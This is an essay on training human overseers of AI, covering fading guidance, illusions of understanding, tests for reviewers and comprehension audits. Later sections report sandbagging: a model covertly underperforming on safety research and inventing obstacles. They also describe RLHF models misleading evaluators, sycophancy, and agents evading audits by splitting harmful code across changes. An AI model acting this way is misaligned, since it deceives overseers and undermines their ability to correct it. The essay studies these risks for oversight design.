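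Explanations that help a beginner can hold back someone more advanced. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) reviews dozens of comparisons in which this happened. Kalyuga attributes it to the limits of working memory, which can hold only a few new items at once. Guidance spares beginners from using up that capacity searching for what to do. More advanced learners already know what to do, so they use it up comparing the guidance with what they know.

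In the table below, a positive effect size means learners did better with more guidance, and a negative one means they did better with less.

| More guidance, compared with less | Beginners | More advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring diagram with explanations, compared with the diagram alone (fault-finding test) | 1.89 | −0.88 |
| Worked examples, compared with exploring freely | 0.69 | −0.33 |
| Slow move from examples to problems, compared with a fast one | 1.30 | −0.47 |

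The first two rows come from experiments that followed the same trainees as they improved. The first experiment is the most relevant to oversight because it tested whether people could find faults. In it, trainees who at first needed the explanations did better without them after a few training sessions.

Most of these experiments were small, so the numbers are uncertain and some of the negative effects could be due to chance. The reversal also doesn't always occur. When a gas simulation varied two quantities at a time, extra pictures helped pupils who knew little science and hindered those who knew more, but when it varied three at once, the pictures helped both groups. Difficult AI work may be more like the second case, with even experienced overseers benefiting from help.

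"Advanced" here means fluent at one kind of task, which can take only weeks to achieve. A senior engineer could be advanced at reviewing web forms and a beginner at reviewing encryption code, so the right amount of help depends on the task as well as the person.

Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named the general problem the assistance dilemma in 2007. Help saves time and prevents confusion, but it takes away practice, and a learner without it may get stuck. Nobody has a formula for the right amount. Kalyuga's review includes a study of engineering students in which beginners did slightly better with whole problems than with faded examples, the opposite of what Renkl and colleagues found. A trainer can at least run a quick test by leaving out one piece of help and seeing whether the overseer still succeeds.

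### Why fading makes little difference on average

In a 2017 meta-analysis of 144 experiments in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, Brian Belland and colleagues found that computer-based scaffolding raised scores by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. The effect was largest among adults, which is encouraging for overseers. It was about the same whether or not the program ever changed the amount of help, although programs that withdraw help should teach more if help eventually gets in the way. How the program decided on these changes, such as by following the learner's performance or a fixed timetable, also made no reliable difference.

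There are several ways to reconcile this with the theory:

- Belland and colleagues compared different studies with one another. Programs that faded their help may also have differed in subject, length or quality, which could hide a benefit.
- Fading may help some learners and hurt others. If a program withdraws help too early for beginners and too late for everyone else, the average effect could be close to zero.
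- In a short experiment, learners may never get good enough for the help to become a burden.
- Learners may fade the help themselves, by ignoring hints they no longer need.

The theory could also be wrong about how much fading matters. The experiments by Renkl and colleagues are better evidence on this question because they varied the fading while holding the number of practice steps constant, but they were small and lasted about an hour.

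There is a reason to withdraw help gradually even if doing so teaches the overseer nothing extra. While the AI is helping, nobody can tell how much of a good review comes from the overseer and how much from the AI.

### What happens when AI help stops

The largest trial to show this took place in a Turkish high school in 2023, and Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published it in 2025. Nearly a thousand pupils had four mathematics sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without notes or AI. During practice, one group had only their books and notes. Another had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. A third group had a GPT-4 tutor that was given the correct solutions, teachers' advice on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

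| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Hint-giving tutor | 127% higher | No reliable difference |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot often just asked it for the answer, which was wrong about half the time. They didn't notice that they were learning less. The tutor prevented this harm, but its pupils did no better in the exam than those who had practised with books. The trial can't show whether the hints made the difference, because the tutor also had the right answers and the chatbot didn't.

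Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar among programmers in an experiment that Anthropic published in January 2026. They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with Trio, a Python library new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The programmers who had used AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group had finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance.

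The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill closest to an overseer's job. Among people who used the assistant, those who handed it the coding or debugging averaged below 40%, while those who asked it about concepts or had it explain its code averaged 65% or more. Only a few people used it in each way, and Shen and Tamkin didn't assign them to do so, so better programmers may have asked better questions. But Contractor and Reyes saw the same pattern among students writing essays.

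Skills that people already have may weaken too. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, before and after the centres introduced an AI system that points out possible growths. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

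These doctors are the closest match to overseers, since they were professionals looking for faults while an AI pointed out possible ones on the screen. But this was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall. The three studies show that people can come to depend on help that nobody withdraws, but none tested whether withdrawing it gradually would prevent this.

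### If the AI is always there

One could object that none of this matters, because overseers will always have AI help. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 90% of technology professionals used AI at work. On this view, an unaided exam tests people under conditions they will never face. The Turkish pupils did much better while they had AI, and perhaps that result is what matters if they could have kept it.

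This is a good objection for many jobs, but an overseer is there mainly for the cases in which the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 900 of 1,000 flawed code changes. An overseer who depends on it completely will approve the other 100. An overseer who can find half of those without help will approve only 50. The whole improvement comes from what the overseer can do when the AI's help has failed. (The flaws that an AI misses may also be the hardest for people to find, so the real improvement could be smaller.)

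The objection does hold for ordinary tools, though. Nobody needs to review code without documentation, a debugger or a way to run tests, and taking these away would only make the training less realistic. A trainer should withdraw the AI's explanations and verdicts but let the overseer keep these tools.

Once the overseer has learned enough, the AI can start helping again. Thys, Dirkx and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding the Scaffold*, propose giving students more access to AI as they improve. Beginners get direct solutions only after making a serious attempt themselves. Intermediate students get freer access, which the system restricts if they start accepting its output uncritically. Advanced students can use AI much as they would work with a colleague, except when a teacher is testing what they can do alone. This can be combined with fading, even though it runs in the opposite direction.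 The overseer first learns to do without the AI's explanations, then gets them back for real work. Thys and colleagues haven't tested their proposal.

### A schedule for reviewing AI-written code

The schedule below combines these ideas. It divides a review into four steps: saying what the change is for, picking an input that could break it, working out what the code does with that input, and giving a verdict. For the averaging function, the risky input is an empty list, the code crashes on it, and the verdict is to reject the change.

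From stage 2 onwards, the overseer works through batches of ten changes, five of them sound and five with a known flaw. Old bugs that have since been fixed are a good source of flawed changes. To pass a batch, the overseer has to approve at least four of the sound changes and reject at least four of the flawed ones for the right reason. They get feedback after each change.

| Stage | Help allowed | Move on after | Go back after |
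|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Full review | The AI supplies all four steps | Explaining three reviews in a row without notes | If stuck, learn the missing basic skills first |
| 2. No verdict | The AI gives the purpose and the risky input | Passing a batch | Failing two batches in a row |
| 3. No risky input | The AI gives only the purpose | Passing a batch | Failing two batches in a row |
| 4. Hints on request | The overseer writes down a judgement, then may ask for hints | Passing a batch with no hint above level 2 | Failing two batches in a row |
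| 5. Alone | Documentation, tests and a debugger, but no AI | Passing two batches at least a week apart | Failing two batches in a row |

Stage 2 removes two steps together, because once the overseer knows that the code crashes on an empty list, the verdict is obvious.

The pass mark is a compromise. Someone who decides by tossing a coin has a 6 in 32 chance of getting at least four out of five right, and has to do it for both the sound and the flawed changes:

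$$\left(\tfrac{6}{32}\right)^2\approx 3.5\%$$

The real chance is lower, since a guesser also has to give the right reason. Someone who approves everything always fails. A good reviewer, who judges 90% of changes correctly, passes with probability

$$\left(0.9^5+5\times0.9^4\times0.1\right)^2\approx 84\%$$

A good reviewer fails about one batch in six by bad luck, so the overseer goes back a stage only after two failures in a row, which would happen to a good reviewer about 2% of the time.

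Experienced overseers should start above stage 1, because help they don't need may slow them down. They can try a stage 5 batch first and drop back one stage at a time until they pass. The trainer should keep a separate record for each kind of change, since someone can be at stage 5 for web forms and stage 2 for encryption. Thys and colleagues also warn that making access depend on what a learner has already shown they can do could hold the learner back, so an overseer should be free to attempt the next stage early.

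At stage 4, the trainer should also look at the record of hints. In QUADRATIC, pupils' speed, errors and requests for help together accounted for 63% of the variation in their scores on an earlier algebra test. Two overseers who both pass a batch may therefore differ in ways that the record of hints shows. Because fading has reliably helped only with familiar kinds of problem, stage 5 should include some kinds of flaw that the earlier stages left out.

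Until an overseer passes stage 5, someone else should approve the real changes. After that, the overseer can use any AI help they like, but should write down their own judgement before looking at the AI's. Every few months they take another stage 5 batch, and if they fail two in a row, they go back to stage 4.

Nobody has tested this schedule, and the number of stages and the pass marks are guesses that an employer should adjust. At 15 minutes a change, an overseer who starts at stage 2 and passes every batch on the first try will spend about twelve and a half hours on the schedule for each kind of change.

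## Testing whether the understanding is real

An overseer can finish a course of lessons and wrongly believe that they understand the AI's reasoning. Psychologists call this an illusion of understanding. Clear writing and patient answers can make it worse, and AI tutors provide plenty of both. The overseer can't detect the illusion through introspection, so someone has to test them.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

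In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people think they can explain how everyday things work until they try. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, set out the procedure:

1. Participants learn to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rate how well they understand the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener.
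3. They write a step-by-step explanation of four of them, saying how each step causes the next.
4. They answer a question that requires understanding the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rate their understanding again.

The second ratings were lower. People overrated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (capital cities), stories (film plots) or procedures (cooking pasta). Other researchers later used two of the original studies to estimate the size of the illusion at 0.49 standard deviations.

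Asking overseers for an explanation is useful because it makes them more modest about their understanding, but the fall in their ratings doesn't show what they are missing. Wilson and Marsh (2024), in *The Transferability of Explanation-Induced Knowledge Reassessment*, had students rate how well they understood 12 household devices and explain six of them. Average ratings fell from 4.12 to 3.40, and the fall was larger for the six devices a student hadn't explained than for the six they had. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people who had tried to explain a zipper also reported knowing less about how snow forms. They add that people often give lower ratings the second time even if nothing has happened in between.

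Overseers may be especially prone to the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which graduates overrated their understanding of their own subject but not of everyday topics. People also overrate themselves when they hear that a topic belongs to their field, or that others around them understand it. An overseer has an expert's job title and colleagues who vouch for the work. Meyers and colleagues mention that people may also overrate their understanding because they mistake access to knowledge for knowledge. Overseers have constant access if they work with an AI that will answer any question.

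### Lessons that feel better than they are

Physics students at Harvard misjudged which of two kinds of class taught them more. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, randomly assigned 149 students to two groups. For a class on static equilibrium, one group heard a polished lecture while the other tried the problems in small groups before seeing the solutions. The two groups swapped for a class on fluids. Both kinds of class used the same handouts and solutions, so the main difference was whether students attempted the problems first.

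After each class, the students rated how much they felt they had learned and took a 12-question test. In the active classes, they scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test than in the lectures but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures follow a normal curve, a typical student from the active class would be at the 68th percentile of the lecture group on the test and at the 29th for perceived learning.

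Deslauriers and colleagues think that students took the effort of solving problems as a sign of poor learning and the smoothness of the lecture as a sign of good learning. The Psychonomic Society's *Avoiding illusions of learning* describes an experiment that isolates the effect of smoothness. Students watched the same material presented either fluently or haltingly. Those who saw the fluent version thought they had learned more, but their test scores were no different.

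Studies disagree on whether students feel they learn less in active classes. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, a survey of university courses, found that 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group work felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. But in the randomised trial *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt they had learned more in the active class. They already had degrees, so they may have been better at judging their own learning. Professional overseers are probably closer to the medical students in experience, though an engineer new to a branch of mathematics is a beginner again.

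Much of what an AI tutor produces resembles an explainer video, a short and confident account of a single topic. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025), in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, tested whether doing exercises after a video helps learners judge their understanding more realistically. In the first study, of 244 physics students, some only watched a video, while others also had to apply what it taught to new situations. The exercises immediately reduced the illusion of understanding by 0.69 standard deviations. In the second study, of 175 students, recall exercises worked about as well as the more demanding exercises over the longer term. Learners who knew least at the start were the most likely to overestimate their understanding.

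A trainer shouldn't decide whether to keep a method based on how much overseers like it or say they are learning from it. An overseer who has only read an AI's explanation should do some exercises before anyone asks whether they have understood it.

### AI explanations and felt understanding

Researchers have found the same illusion when people try to understand an AI's decisions. In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues published *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, which reports one study with 40 people and another with 107 online workers, none of them technical specialists. Participants saw how much each piece of information had raised or lowered individual predictions, and had to work out from these cases how the model behaved in general. They felt they understood it, but rated their understanding lower after the researchers examined it.

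*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) shows how such mistakes arise. In interviews, nine people looked at explanations of a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. They generally read the explanations correctly, but when they wanted information that an explanation didn't show, they often made a plausible assumption without noticing. For example, someone might see that a feature counted against an applicant and infer that raising its value would help, although the chart doesn't show what effect that would have.

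More explanations, on a dashboard or from a chatbot, didn't reliably correct these mistakes. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first points out what the current explanation can't establish, then offers one that can. In a trial with 316 people, this chatbot made participants better at recognising unsupported conclusions. A tutor for overseers could use the same method.

The evidence from a November 2026 study looks encouraging but leaves out the main question. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts explaining a model's predictions, with and without a text written by GPT-5.6 Sol.

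| Average rating, out of 5 | Chart alone | Chart with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| "I understand how the model works" | 3.61 | 3.96 |
| Trust in the model's prediction | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Both differences are statistically solid. But nobody checked whether participants had understood the charts, could spot a wrong prediction, or relied on the model only when it was right. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the texts may have created an illusion of understanding, and recommend such checks where the stakes are high. The texts also partly promote the charts. GPT-5.6 Sol was instructed to include any relevant accuracy improvements, and its text for a circuit-board inspector reports that charts of this kind had raised defect detection from 82% to 93%. That could raise trust without teaching anyone to read the chart. Felt understanding also rose most in this case.

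Experiments with ordinary chatbots have compared feelings with performance more directly:

- Daniela Fernandes and colleagues, in *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser* (2026), had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from a law school entrance test. They scored about three points higher than people normally do without AI, and overestimated their scores by about four. Those who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately.
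- Matthias Lehmann and colleagues, in *AI Meets the Classroom* (2025), found that students learning to program thought a language model had helped them learn more than it had.
- Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025) had people learn about everyday topics from either a chatbot's summary or web links, then write advice. The chatbot group wrote shorter and more generic advice, but they also felt they had learned less.

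The first of these measured what people did while using AI, so it is more relevant to confidence at work than to learning. The last is an exception, because feeling and performance changed in the same direction. From these mixed results, I would guess that chatbot use doesn't always inflate confidence. It does so often enough that an employer can't rely on overseers to report gaps in their own understanding.

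### Illusions in science

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett made the best-known argument that AI will produce illusions of understanding among experts, in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (*Nature*, March 2024). They argue that people rely on what others know and easily mistake it for their own knowledge. Scientists hope to use AI to read the literature, stand in for human participants, analyse data and judge papers. If scientists see AI as a tireless and objective colleague, they will rely on it in the same way.

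Messeri and Crockett expect AI tools to create three illusions among scientists. Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do. They may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. And they may think the tools are neutral, when the tools reflect the views of their developers and those in their training data. If one style of research crowds out the others, fewer people remain who would notice these illusions.

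The article reports no experiment. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) have since found some evidence of the narrowing. Across 41.3 million papers, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by almost 5%. This isn't evidence of an illusion, because a scientist can work on a narrow topic and know that it is narrow.

One reply is that such illusions are much older than AI. The philosophy paper *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argued that scientists may overestimate how deeply they understand. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, list nine kinds, including the belief that a model which predicts well must also explain, and the belief that whoever is explaining something understands it. They aren't responding to Messeri and Crockett, but if they are right, the fair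 comparison for a scientist who uses AI is another scientist with partial understanding.

In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) doubts that incomplete explanations must involve an illusion. Scientists who treat every explanation as provisional and try to refute it know that it may be wrong. Heck recommends formal models and preregistration, in which researchers write down their predictions before they see the data.

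These replies weaken the claim that AI has created a new kind of error, but not the worry about its scale. An AI can produce satisfying explanations faster than anyone can try to refute them. Overseers can still use Heck's remedy by writing down what they expect a program to do before anyone runs it.

### A teacher that misleads

Overseers can overestimate how much they learned from a correct explanation, but they can also thoroughly learn a wrong one. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer count this as an illusion of understanding too, and cite research in which learners felt they understood a topic well after watching a video that presented a common misconception as fact. Asking these learners to repeat the lesson would only confirm that they had followed it.

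A tutor doesn't need bad intentions to do this. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models tune compilers, the programs that turn code into machine instructions. The models often chose settings that worked but gave the wrong reason. When they tuned the training of other models, they often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it. Their explanations were equally coherent in both cases. Two kinds of task are too few to show how common this is, but the results show that neither a good outcome nor a fluent explanation is much evidence that the explanation is true.

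Developers can also make wrong answers more convincing by accident. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (September 2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported that this training made models no better at answering questions about a long text or writing programs. But the share of wrong answers that people accepted, with three to ten minutes to check each answer, rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 points for the programs. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence, and to write code that passed simple tests and was hard to read.

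A 2025 review of the paper's code, posted on the forum LessWrong, casts doubt on this result. It argued that bugs had made the training setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. When the reviewers corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the effect. There is better evidence for the general risk. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. A company that trains an AI tutor on overseers' ratings of its lessons would repeat the mistake, and the results from the physics students suggest which lessons would get the highest ratings.

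The hardest case is a model that teaches badly on purpose. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agentic interpretability relies on a cooperative model. They suggest, though, that a long, probing conversation makes deception harder to keep up, because the model has to avoid contradicting itself. That may be true, but an overseer will notice a contradiction only if they understand both of the conflicting statements.

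Models have since behaved uncooperatively in closely related work. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI called it capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

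These were coding tasks, and nobody has shown that a model teaches overseers badly on purpose. But preparing people to supervise AI is safety work, and people could easily blame a poor lesson on the difficulty of the subject. A developer could copy OpenAI's comparison by asking the model to teach the same material both as training for overseers and as an ordinary course, assigning learners at random to one version, and comparing their scores.

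### A test in five parts

The procedure below tests several of the abilities an overseer may need. Suppose an AI has written code that should lock an account for 15 minutes after five wrong passwords within ten minutes, and has taught an overseer how the code works. The overseer takes the test without the AI's help.

**Predicting unseen cases.** The tester describes a situation that the lesson didn't cover and asks the learner to predict the outcome. For example, if someone enters four wrong passwords, then the right one, then another wrong one, all within ten minutes, is the account locked? The answer depends on whether a correct password resets the count. This test catches people who remember little beyond the lesson's examples, but it misses people who are right for the wrong reason.

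Isaac Newton was once such a person, in a story that Shiffrin and colleagues retell. In the 1690s someone asked him which was most likely: at least one six from six dice, at least two from 12, or at least three from 18. He correctly calculated that it was the first. The chances are 66.5%, 61.9% and 59.7%. But the explanation he gave in words took no account of how likely a six is, so it would apply equally to loaded dice. If a die lands on six a quarter of the time, the order of the first two changes:

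$$1-0.75^{6}\approx 82.2\%\qquad\text{versus}\qquad 1-0.75^{12}-12\times0.25\times0.75^{11}\approx 84.2\%$$

A tester who had asked only about fair dice would have accepted the explanation. A test is more useful if it includes a case where the most likely wrong reason leads to a wrong answer.

**Finding planted errors.** The tester mixes correct and flawed versions of the code and asks the overseer to find each flaw. One version might count wrong passwords by internet address instead of by account, so that an attacker with many addresses never triggers the lock. This test catches people who approve whatever looks competent, but it misses errors the tester didn't think of. People also look harder than usual when they know a test contains errors. With the overseers' agreement, an employer could slip a few flawed changes into their normal work and block the changes from going live.

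One test is to have people **explain without notes** how the code works, and the wording of the question matters. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. Asked "How does the lock work?", someone may say only that it shuts you out after five tries. It is better to ask what happens, step by step, between the fifth wrong password and the locked account. A tester could also copy Wilson and Marsh, who asked for a continuous causal chain "with no gaps" and had two people independently count the causal links in each answer. Explaining exposes gaps that don't show when someone only has to recognise a right answer. But a good talker can recite the AI's lesson, mistakes included, and someone who understands the code may explain it badly. Follow-up questions help with both problems.

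The tester repeats the test with new cases at least a week later. This catches learning that has faded and explanations that the overseer remembered only long enough to repeat. It misses false beliefs, which can last as long as true ones.

**Someone other than the teaching AI should write the test.** If the teaching AI writes the questions, anything it got wrong or left out of the lesson will be wrong or missing in the test as well. The Harvard experiment is a good model. Its test writer worked from a list of learning objectives and never saw the course materials, and the instructors never saw the tests. An outside writer can still share the AI's mistake, and a second AI with similar training may well do so. Where possible, the answer key should therefore come from something other than opinion. The tester can run the login code, for example. There is no equivalent check for a safety argument,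 so this part of the test is weakest for those arguments, even though overseers need it most there.

None of the five directly tests whether an overseer would notice a misleading teacher. To test this, the tester could put a false statement in one of the lessons, such as that a correct password always resets the count. An overseer who checks the lesson against the code will find it. Straight afterwards, the tester should tell anyone who missed it, so that they don't keep the false belief.

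### Scoring confidence against accuracy

The tester should also ask how sure the overseer is of each answer, because overseers decide when to seek a second opinion by how sure they feel. Suppose the overseer judges 20 versions of the login code, ten sound and ten flawed, and says with each verdict how likely it is to be right:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
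| 95% | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| 80% | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 60% | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| All | 20 | 14 | 70% |

Their average confidence was 83.5%, which was 13.5 points higher than their accuracy. They also couldn't tell their correct verdicts from their incorrect ones, since they were no more accurate when 95% sure than when 60% sure.

The Brier score, which weather forecasters use, combines both faults in one number. If $c_i$ is the confidence in verdict $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 when the verdict is right and 0 when it is wrong, then

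$$B=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}(c_i-o_i)^2=\frac{2.725+1.44+0.84}{20}\approx0.25$$

The three numbers on top are the totals for the three confidence levels, and lower scores are better. Someone who says 50% every time also gets 0.25, so this overseer's stated confidence is no more informative than a constant 50%. With the same verdicts and 70% confidence each time, they would have scored 0.21.

The kind of mistake also matters. Suppose the overseer approved nine of the ten sound versions and five of the ten flawed ones. An approval is then weak evidence that the code is sound, because it is only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely for sound code as for flawed code. Suppose also that the three mistakes made at 95% confidence were all approvals of flawed code. A rule that overseers ask a colleague whenever they feel unsure would have caught none of them.

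Twenty cases are too few to be certain that the overseer is overconfident. With 14 right out of 20, their true accuracy could plausibly be from 48% to 85%, which just includes their average confidence. If another 20 cases gave the same results, the range would narrow to about 55% to 82%, and chance would no longer be a good explanation for the overconfidence.

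## Deciding what to do when understanding falls behind

An overseer who passes every test of understanding can still have too little time to apply that understanding. AI agents can submit more work in a day than an organisation's whole staff could study in a week. The organisation then has to decide which work people must understand, how to check that they do, and what to do about the rest.

### How much one reviewer can cover

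Suppose a company's AI agents submit 200 code changes a day, and a reviewer needs 30 minutes to understand one. In an eight-hour day with no breaks, the reviewer covers

$$\frac{8\times 60}{30}=16\ \text{changes},\qquad \frac{16}{200}=8\%$$

A reviewer who approved all 200 changes would have 2.4 minutes for each. Better teaching helps, but if it halved the time needed per change while the agents doubled their output, coverage would still be 8%.

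Most reviewers also have other work. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on reviews. At 30 minutes a change, that is enough time to review 12 to 20 of the 1,000 changes in a five-day week, or 2% at most. Of those asked, 56% said keeping up had become harder since people began writing code with AI, and 22% said it had become easier. Asking the person who submitted a change doesn't always help, because 49% said submitters were now more often unable to explain their changes, while 26% said this happened less often.

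It isn't clear that reviewers have responded by reading less carefully. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, had argued that most teams under this pressure approve changes as a formality, but withdrew the claim after reading a working paper by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton. They studied 655 firms before and after the firms adopted coding agents. After adoption, approvals took 56% longer, comments per change rose by 39%, and bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. Woodruff adds that firms which pay for the analytics software behind this data are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports don't measure outages.

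Public AI projects look worse. Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield examined 2,135 of them for *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Cleaner code would also attract fewer comments, so this is only weak evidence that people understand less. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-generated changes in their GitHub data received no review.

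### Comprehension audits

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed that AI developers audit how well their own researchers understand their work, and stop any work that the researchers doing it can't explain. Lin and colleagues had already argued for a minimum level of understanding, the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, and the audits would be a way to enforce such a minimum.

An audit covers a "contribution", such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how the company trains a model. One contribution may include hundreds of code changes. The auditors examine the people who directed the work and accepted its results, however much of it an AI did. No one has to know everything, but each important aspect must have at least one person who can answer questions about it.

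The auditors are experts, preferably from outside the company, with months of access to its code and staff. They study the contribution without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so nobody has time to cram. The meeting resembles an oral thesis defence and lasts up to about 90 minutes. Contributors may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. They also have to say if an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work, because the audit tests what they understood when they approved it.

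They need to thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and why they made their research decisions. They also need to be very familiar with the findings and how they analysed them. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the whole field often can't.

| Result | Grounds | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Someone can answer adequately on every aspect examined | Optional recommendations |
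| Conditional pass | A gap in a less important area, or one left by a colleague's departure | A manager has to close the gap by a deadline |
| Failure | One critical gap, or a pattern of weak answers on something important | The company pauses release of every system that depends on the work, including for internal use |
| Unable to assess | The meeting doesn't take place in time | The same restrictions, until it does |

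After a failure, the restrictions last until the auditors verify that the team has closed the gap. If a team fails repeatedly, its unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to roll back the affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions normally stay in force during the appeal. Managers are not allowed to punish anyone for a poor result, so people have less reason to hide what they don't know.

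A fictional case shows how a team could fail. Its software runs many training experiments and automatically passes the best-scoring model to other teams. The team lead explains the design well and says that the software leaves out any experiment that stops early. When an auditor asks to see where it does this, they find that the code instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed experiments. An unfinished experiment could therefore win, and nobody knows whether one has. Every change to the code had passed its tests and had a reviewer.

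In another fictional case, an engineer can't justify discarding an odd test result but understands the problem once the auditor raises it. The team passes because the audit tests understanding, not scientific judgement. A pass is poor evidence that the work is sound, so a company would still need to check the work itself.

Nobody has tried a comprehension audit yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of 22 audits, with no binding consequences, which would take auditors about 1,000 hours and the lab's staff about 150. They want two auditors, grading separately, to agree on at least 90% of ratings. They accept that if the pilot found no gaps, it would be unclear whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too weak to detect gaps. One remedy would be to include a few people who had read only an AI's summary of a contribution and see whether the auditors could identify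 them.

Outside auditors may also depend on the lab for income or continued access, which would weaken their independence, so Bodkin and colleagues would prefer a legal mandate under which the lab doesn't choose its auditor. The auditors need to understand the work themselves, but there may be few people who understand the most advanced AI research.

### What a random sample can miss

No company could audit everything, so auditors would examine a sample. Suppose nobody understands 5% of a company's changes. Each randomly chosen change then has a 95% chance of being one that somebody does understand, and the chance that $n$ samples include at least one that nobody understands is

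$$1-0.95^{\,n}$$

With 59 samples this is 95.2%, and with 58 it is just under 95%. If each took 30 minutes, a reviewer could check all 59 in less than four days. Full comprehension audits of all 59 would take nearly 2,700 hours at the pilot's rate of about 45 auditor hours each.

The calculation gives the chance of finding at least one change that nobody understands, not the chance of finding them all. If nobody understands 50 of 1,000 changes, a sample of 59 will contain about three of those 50 on average. That is enough to show that the company has a problem, but it leaves about 47 unidentified. If the sample contains none, the company can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 5%. A rate just below 5% would still mean nearly ten changes a day that nobody understands.

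Rare dangers are much harder to find. If one change in 1,000 is dangerous, 59 samples have only a 5.7% chance of including one:

$$1-0.999^{59}\approx 5.7\%$$

Reaching a 95% chance would take 2,995 samples, which is about 187 days' work for the reviewer in the example. Auditors can improve the odds by looking first at risky areas, such as code that controls access to data or changes that drew unusually few comments. But an agent that knew these signs could avoid them.

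An agent can't avoid a truly random sample in this way, but the reviewer could still miss a dangerous change in it. If the reviewer recognises only one dangerous change in ten, the 5.7% falls to about 0.6%. The agent could also spread one harmful function over 20 changes, each harmless and easy to understand alone. A reviewer could sample several, understand each correctly and see nothing wrong. Auditing whole contributions partly solves this, because the auditors look at what the changes do together.

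### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

These calculations assume that a reviewer is as good at the end of a year as at the beginning. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that working with agents gradually destroys the abilities needed to oversee them. The paper starts from an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As an automated system improves, its operators get less practice, so they are less prepared for the rare cases in which they have to step in.

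In their argument, an agent produces plans, messages and actions faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for permission. People tire of this and start approving without paying attention. Since they no longer do the work themselves, they also lose the skill to judge it. If the developer then treats approvals as a sign of success and trains the agent on them, the agent learns to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve.

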